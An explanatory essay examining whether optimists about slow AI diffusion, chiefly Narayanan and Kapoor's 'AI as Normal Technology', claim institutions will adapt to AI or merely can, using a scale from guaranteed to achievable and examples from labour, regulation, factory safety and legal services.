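# Do optimists about slow AI diffusion claim that institutions will adapt, or only that they can?

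## The slow-diffusion argument and the charge against it

Diffusion is the social process by which use of a technology spreads, including the changes to organisations, laws and norms that this requires. It is usually slow, and electricity, computers and the internet each took several decades to spread through the economy. The diffusion lag is the time between a technical capability becoming available and its wide, productive use. Some writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to show a similar lag. A diffusion-lag optimist expects AI's effects to be manageable at least partly because diffusion is slow. The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in April 2025 with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

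If an optimist about slow diffusion writes that society will have decades to adjust to AI, the literal claim is only about time. Society might still fail to adjust, just as a tenant given six months' notice may not find another flat before the six months run out. But people tend to mention the time available in order to reassure, and a reader can easily come away believing that society will adjust. Critics think this reassurance rests on an assumption about institutions that the optimists have not defended.

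### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on the gap between a working AI system and a changed society, which they divide into four stages in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Invention is developing new AI methods that improve what AI can do. Innovation is developing products and applications that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use one. Diffusion is the wider process by which adoption increases, and for a disruptive enough technology it may require firms to reorganise and societies to change their norms and laws.

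*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan with the same title as the essay, follows one example through all four stages. The invention is the large language model, a system that learns from huge quantities of text to produce text and program code. A model alone is of limited use to programmers, who need a tool that opens files, shows proposed changes and runs the result. The innovation is a code editor built around the model. Early adoption begins when individuals use AI to create simple apps. The slides label the last stage "adaptation" and give "extreme personalization" as the example, which presumably means that people come to expect programs made for their own needs instead of software written for millions of customers. Much besides the model would have to change before that became ordinary. Software firms would need something else to sell, and somebody would have to take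 responsibility when a home-made program loses a customer's data.

Each stage calls for its own kind of evidence. Benchmarks, standard tests of a model's abilities, measure invention. The slides propose uplift studies for innovation, which compare how well professionals work with and without a product. Surveys can show how many people have begun to use it, but only economic indicators show whether that use is substantial. Many people can take up a product without using it much. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study by Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most of them used it so seldom that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. The 40% figure is evidence of fast adoption, but the share of work hours is closer to what diffusion means.

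Something slows the process at every stage. Researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others. Developers often find that a model can do a task, but not reliably enough to sell. Users need time to learn what a product is good for and where it is dangerous, and organisations, laws and norms change more slowly still. The stages also feed back into one another, since developers learn from use. A game-playing program can run this kind of loop in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades. They improved as they drove on more realistic roads and gathered better data, and each round had to stay within safe limits.

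The speed-limit argument follows from this: AI's effects arrive only through diffusion, and diffusion goes no faster than people and institutions can change. Progress in AI methods does not directly affect the argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a follow-up to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say that they expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, and that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of their view. To defeat the argument, a critic therefore has to challenge its account of society rather than point to a better model.

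### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" technology, but they still forecast transformative effects "on the timescale of decades". Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, which are general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies used across the whole economy. They contrast this view with the idea of AI as a superintelligence, a separate and highly autonomous entity that might escape human control. They use the phrase "AI is normal technology" to describe present AI, predict the foreseeable future and prescribe how people should treat the technology. Their prediction is a median outcome, the middle of the range of futures they think possible, and they attach no probabilities to it. In policy they prefer resilience to nonproliferation, meaning measures that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export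 controls on hardware or a ban on releasing models for anyone to download.

Resilience is a society's capacity to limit, withstand and recover from harm, built up before the harm occurs. The essay takes the core of the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who define it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm" and list it alongside three other ways of governing a new technology: analysing its risks in advance, taking precautions against it, and making people liable for the damage they do. Narayanan and Kapoor say resilience should make harm less severe when it occurs and less likely when there is a shock, meaning a sudden change in what people can do with AI. For example, if thieves steal the weights of a powerful model (the numbers that training produces and that make the model work), whether anyone suffers depends on how well defended the likely targets are. Most of that defence has to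 be in place beforehand. The measures in the essay include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise inside government, so a society can have a great deal of resilience or hardly any.

The label "normal technology" is still disputed. In November 2026, Watters (2026) spoke against it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, part of a lecture series on AI in education. Days earlier, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) included remarks to a meeting of historians that described people's uptake of generative AI as so normal that it was boring.

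### Technological and social determinism

The essay "rejects technological determinism", and its authors are accused of the opposite error. The terms for both errors come from an older argument about media and machines.

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines what happens to society. Chandler (1995), in *Technological or Media Determinism*, a survey of the debate, describes it as the theory that technical developments are the sole or prime cause of social change, while human factors and social arrangements are secondary. He distinguishes a hard version from a soft one. Hard determinists hold that a technology is sufficient, or at least necessary, for some form of society, and that certain consequences are inevitable or highly probable. Soft determinists say only that a technology makes things possible, which a given society may or may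 not take up. Chandler illustrates the soft version with the historian Lynn White's remark that "a new device merely opens a door; it does not compel one to enter."

In Chandler's account, social determinism is the opposite view, that social and political factors entirely determine technologies and techniques. He remarks that it can leave individuals as little room to act as extreme technological determinism leaves to society. Social explanations therefore may not restore human choice, though people often turn to them believing that they do. Scholars more commonly hold that society conditions technology without wholly determining it. Chandler also cites the critic Raymond Williams, who takes determination to mean setting limits and exerting pressures, within which people can still act in different ways.

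Few writers take either extreme position. Paragas and Lin (2016), in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, treat the two determinisms as "a continuum, rather than a dichotomy". They surveyed theories of new media and sorted them along two axes. The first runs from theorists who see technology as an external reality that acts on people to those who see it as something people construct. The second runs from those who expect technology to preserve the social order to those who expect it to upset that order. Both works deal with communications media, but their definitions can be applied to AI with little difficulty. If the positions form a continuum, calling someone a determinist tells the reader little unless it is clear how strong a determinism is meant. Chandler also warns that many social scientists use "determinist" as a term of abuse.

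The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject technological determinism partly because so much public talk about AI assumes it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) contrasts academic specialists, who mostly hold that society shapes technology, with politicians and engineers who speak of AI as an outside force to which people must adjust. Its main example is an October 2025 video lecture by the US senator Bernie Sanders. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in their guide that the social effects of a powerful technology emerge from its interactions with people, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. They point out that AI companions surprised most observers, while the AI manipulation of elections that many had predicted had not materialised by September 2025.

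The charge is that an author who concludes from slow diffusion that AI's effects will be manageable has assumed that institutions will use the time well. If so, the author treats successful adaptation as automatic, just as a technological determinist treats the effects of machines, and has replaced one determinism with another.

The critics use "social determinism" more narrowly than Chandler's survey does. A social determinist in Chandler's sense could be a pessimist who thinks that the distribution of power in a society determines what AI will do, and that the results will be bad. The critics mean someone who treats a good outcome as assured, so their charge combines a claim about causes with a claim about results. It is easy to see how readers arrive at this charge. A course page at Aalborg University summarises Narayanan and Kapoor as arguing that "existing institutions are sufficient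 to maintain human control". In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and add that this requires no drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs. That addition gives the summary some support, but the summary also turns "can and should" into a claim that the means of control already exist.

### Adaptation for use and adaptation for governance

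Much of the confusion comes from two meanings of "adapt". Adaptation for use happens when people and organisations learn to profit from a technology. Adaptation for governance happens when laws, regulators, courts and norms change to limit the technology's harms or share out its gains.

The standard case of adaptation for use is the electrification of factories, which the Knight First Amendment Institute essay takes from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little effect on productivity statistics, and factory owners who switched to it found no substantial gain in efficiency. The gains came after they redesigned the whole factory layout around the production line, which also required different ways of organising work, more autonomy for workers, and new hiring and training practices. Industries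 had to find the right arrangement by experiment.

The essay's example of adaptation in governance is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices in which automated high-frequency trading is usually thought to have played a part. New curbs on trading followed, including circuit breakers, which halt the market when prices fall too far too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor offer this as a model of what societies "can and must" do when AI enters a new area where mistakes have serious consequences.

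The two cases differ in who had a reason to act. A factory owner who got the new layout right kept much of the profit, and competitors had a motive to copy it. No single trading firm stood to gain by stopping its own machines while the others kept running, so the remedy had to come from an authority with power over all of them, and it came after the crash. But the two kinds of adaptation are distinguished by their purpose, and a legislature can carry out either. For example, the ESIGN Act of 2000, a US statute, helped businesses and customers use the internet by making electronic signatures legally valid.

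Adapting to use a technology does not ensure that institutions also adapt to govern it. Social media companies and their users adapted to recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what appears in a feed, with great commercial success, but Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that regulators "have been slow to act" on the harms. Institutional change therefore plays two roles in the optimists' case. In the speed-limit argument, the slow pace of institutional change holds AI back, and the relevant changes are mostly those that make AI useful. The hope that AI's effects will prove manageable depends much more on governance, where slow institutions help only if they eventually act.

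## Guaranteed, likely or achievable: how to tell the claims apart

An optimist who says institutions will eventually act on AI could mean that they are certain to, that they probably will, or that they could if a legislature passed the right laws. A writer can move from one claim to another within a paragraph, so the scale below separates five levels. It applies both to how institutions adapt to use AI and to how they adapt to govern it.

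| Level | What the author claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Guaranteed | Institutions will adapt whatever anyone does | One comparable case in which they failed |
| 2. Default | Institutions will adapt unless something blocks them | Cases in which nothing blocked them and they still failed |
| 3. Likely | Institutions will probably adapt, given how people usually behave | A poor record, or strong incentives to do nothing |
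| 4. Achievable | Institutions can adapt if governments or firms adopt certain named policies | Evidence that the policies would not work, or that nobody could carry them out |
| 5. Merely possible | Nothing rules adaptation out | Proof that it cannot happen |

A literal guarantee that institutions will adapt is a strange thing to believe in, because institutions adapt only through what people do. Someone who believes in it must think that if one regulator fails, another is bound to step in, or that public anger will build until institutions change. Critics who accuse the optimists of social determinism are attributing a belief of this kind to them.

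A default is easier to confuse with a likelihood. A tenant who pays rent by standing order will pay next month by default, because the bank sends the money unless the account is empty. A tenant who has brought the rent in cash for six years will probably pay next month too, but only if she makes the effort again. Courts are closer to the standing order. Some people injured by AI products will sue, judges have to decide the cases before them, and liability rules build up even if nobody sets out to write any. Legislatures are closer to the tenant who pays in cash, because they can always do nothing.

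A default need not be probable. If the first tenant's account is usually empty, the standing order usually fails. So an author who relies on a default also has to explain what could block it and how often. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe one obstacle, the difficulty of attributing harm to a product. Attribution is fairly easy after a transport accident but extremely hard with social media, and they suggest this as one reason regulators have been slow. The same difficulty limits courts, which can do little about an injury that nobody can trace to a defendant.

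### Who adapts, by when and at what cost

Even when it is clear whether an author thinks adaptation is guaranteed, likely or achievable, the claim is incomplete until the author specifies who adapts, by when, and how much harm occurs in the meantime. When the journalist Derek Thompson writes that regulations "eventually catch up" with a new technology, he doesn't say when they will or how much harm will come first, so his claim could be true even of a transition that nobody would want to repeat.

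Factory safety is an example. The survey *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* describes American manufacturing in 1900 as extraordinarily risky by modern standards, because most machines and power sources had no guards. In the early twentieth century, investigators in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, marked each death at work on a calendar and counted 526 in a single year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shutting Down the ‘Death Calendar’*. The number shocked the country, but business interests fought the reforms, and decades passed before comprehensive federal laws protected workers. The United States eventually regulated factory safety, but too late to help the workers recorded on that calendar.

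The same history shows why it matters who adapts. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* credits the century's improvement in workplace safety to individual workers, unions, employers, government agencies and scientists such as Alice Hamilton. Saying that "society adapted" hides the fact that some of them spent years fighting others. An author may also be more confident about some actors than about others. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that users tend to change their behaviour "slowly but predictably", but they call the reform of "sclerotic institutions" much more uncertain. Assigning a single level of confidence to their claims about "adaptation" would therefore misrepresent their view.

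A general claim that institutions are adapting can leave out how much harm continues, as railway deaths show. *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* gives annual death rates for trainmen, the men who braked and coupled the cars. Between 1889 and 1901, the rate at which American trainmen died while coupling cars fell by more than half, from 1.73 to 0.78 per thousand. Their death rate from all causes fell much less, from 8.52 to 7.35, and was higher in 1901 than in 1895. Among British trainmen, the rate from all causes fell from 4.26 to 2.21 over the same period. An author in 1901 could truthfully have written that the railways were learning to protect their workers, even though an American trainman was still more than three times as likely to die at work as a British one.

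The comparison is rough, because the two countries' railways differed in more than their safety rules. But both countries had trains over the same twelve years, so neither the technology nor the passage of time can explain the difference. This counts against the claim that adaptation is guaranteed on any useful timetable, but it is consistent with the claim that adaptation is achievable.

### Conditional claims, predictions and prescriptions

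"If we regulate, the race ends" and "the race will end" are different claims. The race here is a race to the bottom, in which companies that cut corners on safety drive out the careful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor list past examples in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, including fire safety in the garment industry, food safety in meatpacking, and steamboats. They argue that once regulation forces companies to bear the costs of their poor safety practices, "the race goes away". This is a conditional claim, and it could be true even if no regulator ever acted. Concluding that the race will end requires the further premise that regulators will act. That premise is easy to overlook because "once", unlike "if", suggests that the regulation is expected.

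In *Conditional Optimism*, the economist Paul Romer uses two children to distinguish two kinds of optimism. One child is waiting for presents, which Romer calls complacent optimism. The other is thinking about building a treehouse and knows it will take wood, nails and friends willing to help, which he calls conditional optimism. Romer's own view of climate change is conditional in this sense. He thinks that if policies gradually steer innovation towards beneficial discoveries, people can end extreme poverty and start to reduce the harm they do to the environment. The policy he has in mind is a tax on greenhouse gases that starts very low and rises on a schedule everyone knows, so that inventors start looking for ways to avoid it long before the tax becomes a burden.

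Romer is confident about what such a policy would achieve, but much less confident that the United States will adopt it soon, and he expects that getting it to take the lead will be difficult. Someone who read only about the policy's benefits, and missed the condition that it be adopted, would think him far more optimistic than he is. He also explains how people come to overlook that condition. Technological progress has cost so little compared with its benefits that it "seems to be free", although people had to do things to produce it. The improvement in factory safety could look free in the same way to someone who didn't know about the unions.

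Whether a charge of determinism against slow-diffusion optimists can succeed depends on whether they claim that adaptation is guaranteed, likely or achievable. The same question arises about the philosopher Karl Popper's attack on historicism, which Mises Wire describes as the view that scientific laws let people predict the future, with Marxism as its example. One possible reply is that Marx made no unconditional predictions and only pointed to tendencies that are not inevitable. If so, Popper's argument may not apply to Marx, because Popper accepted conditional predictions. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes the 1957 preface in which Popper allows economists to test a theory by predicting what will happen "under certain conditions".

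An author who recommends something has not predicted that anyone will do it, so prescriptions need separate treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as "as much a prescription as a prediction", because human and political choices keep very different futures open, including the one in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives rapidly. They sometimes mix the two in one sentence. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that market forces will in many cases give companies enough incentive to prevent accidents, then recommend that "safety regulation should fill any gaps". Readers have to look elsewhere in the essay to learn whether they expect regulation to do so.

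### Rules for reading a claim's strength

An author's verb is evidence of what they mean but not proof, because English speakers use "will" for both certainties and confident guesses. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor write that as automation increases, "humans will adapt" and turn to tasks that machines do not yet do. "Likely" is a fairer reading of this than "guaranteed", because they present their predictions as a median outcome and admit that they cannot be certain of them. The sentence is also about people finding new work, so it is not evidence of what Narayanan and Kapoor expect from regulators.

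An explicit disclaimer is better evidence of what a writer is claiming than the choice of verb, as long as the reader checks what the disclaimer covers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that efforts to defend schools, hospitals and power grids against AI-assisted cyberattacks "are not automatic; they require investment and planning". That rules out the view that those efforts are guaranteed or will happen by default. They also deny that the AI transition will be "smooth by default". This second disclaimer is about disruption during the transition, and a person could accept it while still feeling certain that the eventual outcome will be good.

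An argument may depend on a stronger claim than its author admits to, and a disclaimer doesn't change that. Suppose a writer grants that nothing is certain and then concludes that nobody has to prepare for failure. That conclusion follows only if success is close to guaranteed. It is fair to report both the writer's modest claim and the stronger one the argument requires, because quoting only the disclaimer would make the writer seem more cautious than the argument is, while quoting only the conclusion would leave out the uncertainty the writer acknowledged.

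If an author lists policies and the good outcome depends on them, the list suggests that the author thinks adaptation is merely achievable. A reader can test this by asking whether the author would still expect things to go well if nobody adopted the policies. If so, the author is claiming that adaptation is the default or is likely, and the policies are meant to bring the good outcome sooner or more cheaply.

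Even afterwards, it can be hard to tell whether an outcome depended on a policy. A CDC report found that deaths at work in the United States generally declined between 1980 and 1997, but its data were not enough to identify the reasons. Better regulation, mechanisation, changes in the mix of industries and improved care for injured workers may all have helped. Two optimists could have proposed the same safety rules in 1980, one believing that deaths would fall only if the government adopted them and the other believing that deaths would fall anyway as dangerous industries declined. The fall in deaths would not have shown which of them was right.

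### Four sentences

The rules are easier to apply to short invented sentences than to whole essays. The first example is "Society always adapts to its machines." Although it doesn't contain the word "will", it presents adaptation as guaranteed, because "always" rules out failure. It doesn't specify who adapts, by when or what is lost in the process. A list of past successes alone would justify "likely" at most.

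"Insurers will probably make hospitals audit their AI systems within ten years, because errors cost insurers money" is a claim of likelihood. The author names the actor, the deadline and the actor's motive, so a critic can dispute specific points. The claim leaves out what would be lost during those ten years, including any harm to patients. Deleting "probably" would make the sentence sound stronger, but the claim would still rest on an incentive, and people do not always follow their incentives.

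Someone who writes "If Congress funds a testing agency, dangerous diagnostic software will disappear from hospitals" is claiming only that the outcome is achievable, because the "will" depends on an "if". The writer might think that Congress will never spend the money. The chance that the software disappears depends partly on the chance that Congress funds the agency.

The sentence "As AI enters hiring, we can and must regulate it" is ambiguous. "Can" means that regulation is achievable and "must" recommends it, but neither word predicts it, and "we" could be legislators or the whole public. The next sentence may show which claim the author is relying on. If it is "Congress should start this year", regulation only has to be achievable. If it is "Job applicants therefore have little to fear", regulation has to be likely, and to arrive before the software wrongly rejects many of them.

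Narayanan and Kapoor predict that slow diffusion will remain the norm in high-consequence tasks. In the next sentence, which introduces the Flash Crash, they use "at any rate" to move to their own "can and must" claim about regulation. That phrase suggests, but does not prove, that they mean the prediction to hold without the new regulation.

### Between inevitable and achievable

Optimists may think that successful adaptation is guaranteed, likely or only achievable. A critic can quote "humans will adapt" as evidence that they think it inevitable, and a defender can cite their policy proposals as evidence that they think it only achievable, but both overlook the possibility that they think it likely. Achievability alone is no reason to expect AI's effects to be manageable, because institutions may fail to act, just as a patient with a curable illness may refuse the medicine. Anyone who expects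 a good outcome must think that institutions will adapt by default, or that they are likely to, perhaps because the necessary policies are likely to pass.

Neither belief is determinism. A woman can expect her brother to keep a promise without thinking that he has no choice. Her expectation could still be foolish, and someone could show that by pointing to promises he has broken. Most of the dispute about slow diffusion belongs at these two middle levels, where the question is how institutions have behaved and whether AI gives them reason to behave differently. A critic who could show that legislatures usually wait for a disaster, and then take decades to act, would seriously weaken the optimists' case even if no optimist had ever believed that adaptation was guaranteed.

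## What Narayanan and Kapoor say about the economy and public institutions

### The status of the thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor say their Knight First Amendment Institute essay states a worldview and does not defend a single proposition or answer every counterargument. That makes it hard to assign the whole essay one level of confidence. Its description of present AI is either right or wrong today, while its prescription is advice that governments may ignore. Its prediction extends only to a world in which AI is far more advanced than now and people spend much of their working lives controlling it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to know what comes after that. They compare their position to the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have foreseen electricity or computers.

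Their refusal to attach probabilities to a median outcome is slightly awkward, because a median by definition has half of the probability on each side. A median also gives no information about the extremes, so someone could agree that the middle case is gradual change over decades and still see a one in five chance of mass unemployment. They explain their refusal later in the essay, when they discuss estimates of catastrophic risk. An insurer can price car accidents by counting past accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. For AI, there is neither a useful set of past cases nor a precise model, so forecasters report personal judgments that often differ by orders of magnitude.

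In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor added that their own view and the one behind *AI 2027* are coherent wholes that do not mix well. They infer that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale than slightly wrong". Possible futures would then fall into two clusters with little in between. That makes the median even less informative, because it would lie inside the larger cluster however bad the other one was. When the *AI 2027* authors ask them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look much as it did in 2025. They won't describe 2035 or 2045, because they think such scenarios mean something only to people who already hold the other worldview.

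The guide also reduces what a supporter has to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor call their core claim "very weak" and almost tautological, since it explains how AI capabilities cause social effects without including the particular effects they forecast. A person could therefore accept the framework and still expect the job market to go badly. They also concede in the guide that human choices might still lead to the world of *AI 2027*, which they could hardly do if they thought successful adaptation was guaranteed.

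### If AI comes to improve itself

In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their "whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. They do not expect this to lead to superintelligence. Many of the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better drug designed by AI would still have to go through a trial. But recursive self-improvement would make them less confident in their thesis, and outsiders can look for signs of it.

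There are more signs than in 2025 that AI is speeding up AI development. In November 2026 Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an AI safety non-profit, published a study of the AI developer Anthropic. *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee, quotes the main finding: by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help in writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Anthropic also commissioned the study while preparing to sell shares to the public. The OpenAI employee mentions sceptics who credit much of the progress to Anthropic's spending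 on computing power, which has grown even faster than the models' abilities.

A doubling of pace at one company is not the event described in the footnote. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that automation would gradually play a larger role in AI development. But they also wrote in the guide that the AI community was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, and that claim is harder to defend now than when they published it.

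Their emphasis has also shifted. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one that recursive self-improvement might cause. He told the audience to take that possibility seriously, though he was not very worried about it himself. The condition, which had been in a footnote ten months earlier, was part of the keynote's first argument.

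### When AI would stop being normal

Two months after the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed on a clearer condition with three of the *AI 2027* authors. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), their joint statement in *Asterisk* magazine, holds that AI will be a normal technology before "strong AGI", but would not be one if somebody developed and deployed it within the next decade. They define strong AGI as systems that learn, adapt, generalise, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and that do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

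This condition matters for the labour forecast. When machines took over earlier tasks, people moved to work that machines could not do. Strong AGI would by definition be better than people at moving to new tasks, so it would also outcompete displaced workers for their next jobs. The signatories write that if that happened within a decade, the normal technology view would have failed or would no longer be useful.

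Deployment is part of the condition because Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to develop through feedback from the real world, which would limit the pace. According to the Asterisk statement, they treat it as a joint property of a system and its environment, and do not believe a laboratory can produce it by making language models larger. If strong AGI emerged slowly, their framework might remain helpful for much of its development, though they consider the endpoint too distant to plan for. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Both groups accept that workers could not adapt to strong AGI in the usual way, but they disagree about whether it will arrive soon enough to matter.

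### Workers

Narayanan and Kapoor make separate arguments about the economy and about safety, and they write in the guide that a reader can coherently accept one without the other. In May 2026, they noted that Derek Thompson agreed with them about slow effects on the labour market but disagreed about the risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor say "humans will adapt" as part of an argument about prices. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that once a machine does a task, the cost and value of that task tend to drop sharply compared with the cost of human labour. People then turn to other tasks, some of which may not exist yet. Because the set of economically valuable tasks keeps changing in this way, a machine that could do everything people did for pay in 2025 would not necessarily make human work unnecessary.

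This argument is about the economy as a whole and gives individual workers no assurance. Narayanan and Kapoor report that copywriters and translators have already seen substantial job losses. They also list massive job losses in specific occupations among the risks that become far more important than catastrophes if AI is a normal technology. "Humans will adapt" can be true even if the people who lose their jobs don't get the new ones.

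The Asterisk statement repeats this forecast with a hedge. Before strong AGI, when AI becomes able to automate a task, the people who performed it "will probably be able to switch to another". This is the best evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor mean "likely" when they write "will". It isn't decisive, because people with very different views agreed on the wording, and the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who brought them together, wrote the first draft. The hedged sentence also doesn't specify what the new task would pay. Elsewhere in the statement, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that, for at least the next 50 years, there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI.

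Some of Narayanan's phrasing is much more confident. In slides presented at a World Bank conference, he sums up the future of labour as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." He supports this with the history of the internet, which now mediates most knowledge work. Over a few decades, it had small effects on productivity, devastated some professions and helped people in the great majority of jobs.

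The slides also cover radiology. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Yet projections show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan remarks that nobody seems to have identified anything radiologists do better than AI that would explain this, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. The case is good evidence against confident forecasts of replacement. It is weaker evidence that other jobs will survive, because without knowing why radiologists are still in demand, we can't tell which other occupations will stay in demand for the same reason.

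Their account of how people will supervise AI comes closest to describing adaptation that happens by itself. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI systems and specifying what they should do, much as factory work came to include monitoring assembly lines and programming robots. They expect market forces to drive most of this change, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. They also expect the risks of handing over too much control to act as "a natural check". This prediction counts as a default on the scale of confidence, because employers will bring the change about by pursuing their own interests.

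Narayanan and Kapoor mention one thing that could block the change. Firms will always be tempted to let AI complete larger tasks from end to end, because people slow a process down. Firms also have less incentive to prevent errors when someone else bears the harm. If a bank's software wrongly refuses good borrowers, the borrowers bear most of the cost, and the bank may never find out what it lost. Narayanan and Kapoor write that regulation "can and should" help keep people in control. They are recommending an addition to the market's incentives, which suggests that they don't think those incentives will always be enough.

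In the Seoul keynote, Narayanan said that jobs of the future will be radically different and that "a lot of adaptation will be needed", which leaves open whether people will adapt. He advised the researchers in his audience to build skills that complement AI, and warned that if they accepted that AI would take over much of their work, the political backlash against the technology would grow. This suggests he thinks adaptation depends on what people choose to do.

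### Benefits that depend on policy

Narayanan and Kapoor are less confident that society will make good use of AI. In the policy part of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which comes after the forecasts in the first half, they write that achieving AI's benefits "is not guaranteed and requires action from policymakers", and that "progress is not automatic". They cite the scholar Jeffrey Ding, who has shown that countries differ greatly in their capacity to spread innovations through their economies. These points all concern how society adapts in order to use AI.

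Those sentences alone would put the benefits at "achievable", but other passages make a stronger claim. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast transformative economic effects over decades without making the forecast depend on any particular reform, and the Asterisk statement includes an expectation of gradual, year-on-year growth like that which followed electricity or the internet. They seem to expect AI to spread even if governments did nothing new, though more slowly. So they claim that some economic benefit is likely to arrive eventually, and that large benefits that arrive early and reach most people are achievable with the right policies.

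Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of helpful regulation support the claim that institutions can adapt. Besides electronic signatures, they cite small drones. It was unclear how liability law applied to drones until the US Federal Aviation Administration issued rules in 2016. Drone registrations and the number of certified pilots then rose quickly, and businesses found more uses for drones. Registrations alone are weak evidence, since requiring owners to register can raise the count without anyone buying another drone. The spread of new uses is better evidence. But Narayanan and Kapoor picked two successes to illustrate what regulation can do. They did not count the industries that waited for clear rules and never got them, so the examples cannot show how often regulators provide such rules.

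They also explain how a law could hinder adaptation. If a legislature classed all AI used in hiring as high-risk, a program that merely turns scanned application forms into text would face the same requirements as one that decides whom to reject. A law that distinguishes only between fully automated decisions and all others would discourage firms from trying the many forms of oversight in between. A legislature can therefore act quickly and still adapt badly, so the number of new AI laws does not measure successful adaptation.

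Narayanan and Kapoor predict that adaptation will fall short in one area if governments leave it to the market. Workforce training, AI literacy and open government data become more valuable as automation increases, but private companies will probably invest too little in them because they are public goods, which benefit people whether or not they have paid. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments invest in them instead, but don't predict that governments will.

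Their proposals for sharing the gains are also recommendations. They want governments to compensate people who lose from automation, strengthen social safety nets and consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts. Some AI companies have already made deals with publishers to use their articles, but Narayanan and Kapoor think many exploit the publishers, who can't bargain collectively. They note that governments could require negotiation under a regulator's supervision.

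Narayanan and Kapoor are much less optimistic about how the gains will be distributed. If AI is normal technology, they expect its downsides to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, such as inequality, and they point to the harsh working conditions and exploitation of the Industrial Revolution. Their median outcome could include a great deal of hardship, so they do not seem to be promising that institutions will distribute the gains fairly.

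### Reforming public institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor are least confident about reforming public institutions. Their guide gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the enormous costs of failing to modernise have become apparent. Although they are supposed to be social determinists, their example contradicts any claim that institutions adapt once the need is obvious. They describe such reforms as prerequisites for adopting technology effectively.

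In the same guide they admitted that they were only beginning to work out which reforms AI would require, and said they planned to write about some of them with Justin Curl, a law student at Harvard. In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (February 2026), Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that advanced AI "will not, by default," help consumers get the legal outcomes they want at lower cost. They identified three bottlenecks. Rules against practising law without a licence, and restrictions on what kinds of organisation may offer legal services, can keep consumers from using what AI makes possible. Litigation is adversarial, so if both sides use AI to produce more documents, neither gets a better result. And even if AI saved more work than it created, cases would still move at the pace of the people who must take part.

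*YLS AI policy and the legal system*, a set of slides on Curl's website, presents the argument as a chart. For each bottleneck, the chart gives the effect of AI without reform, such as higher productivity without better outcomes. The steps leading to a "positive transformation of legal services" are labelled "with reform". Someone could accept the whole chart and still expect lawyers to defeat every reform. The chart presents cheaper legal help as achievable, and the essay's title alone rules out the idea that it will happen automatically.

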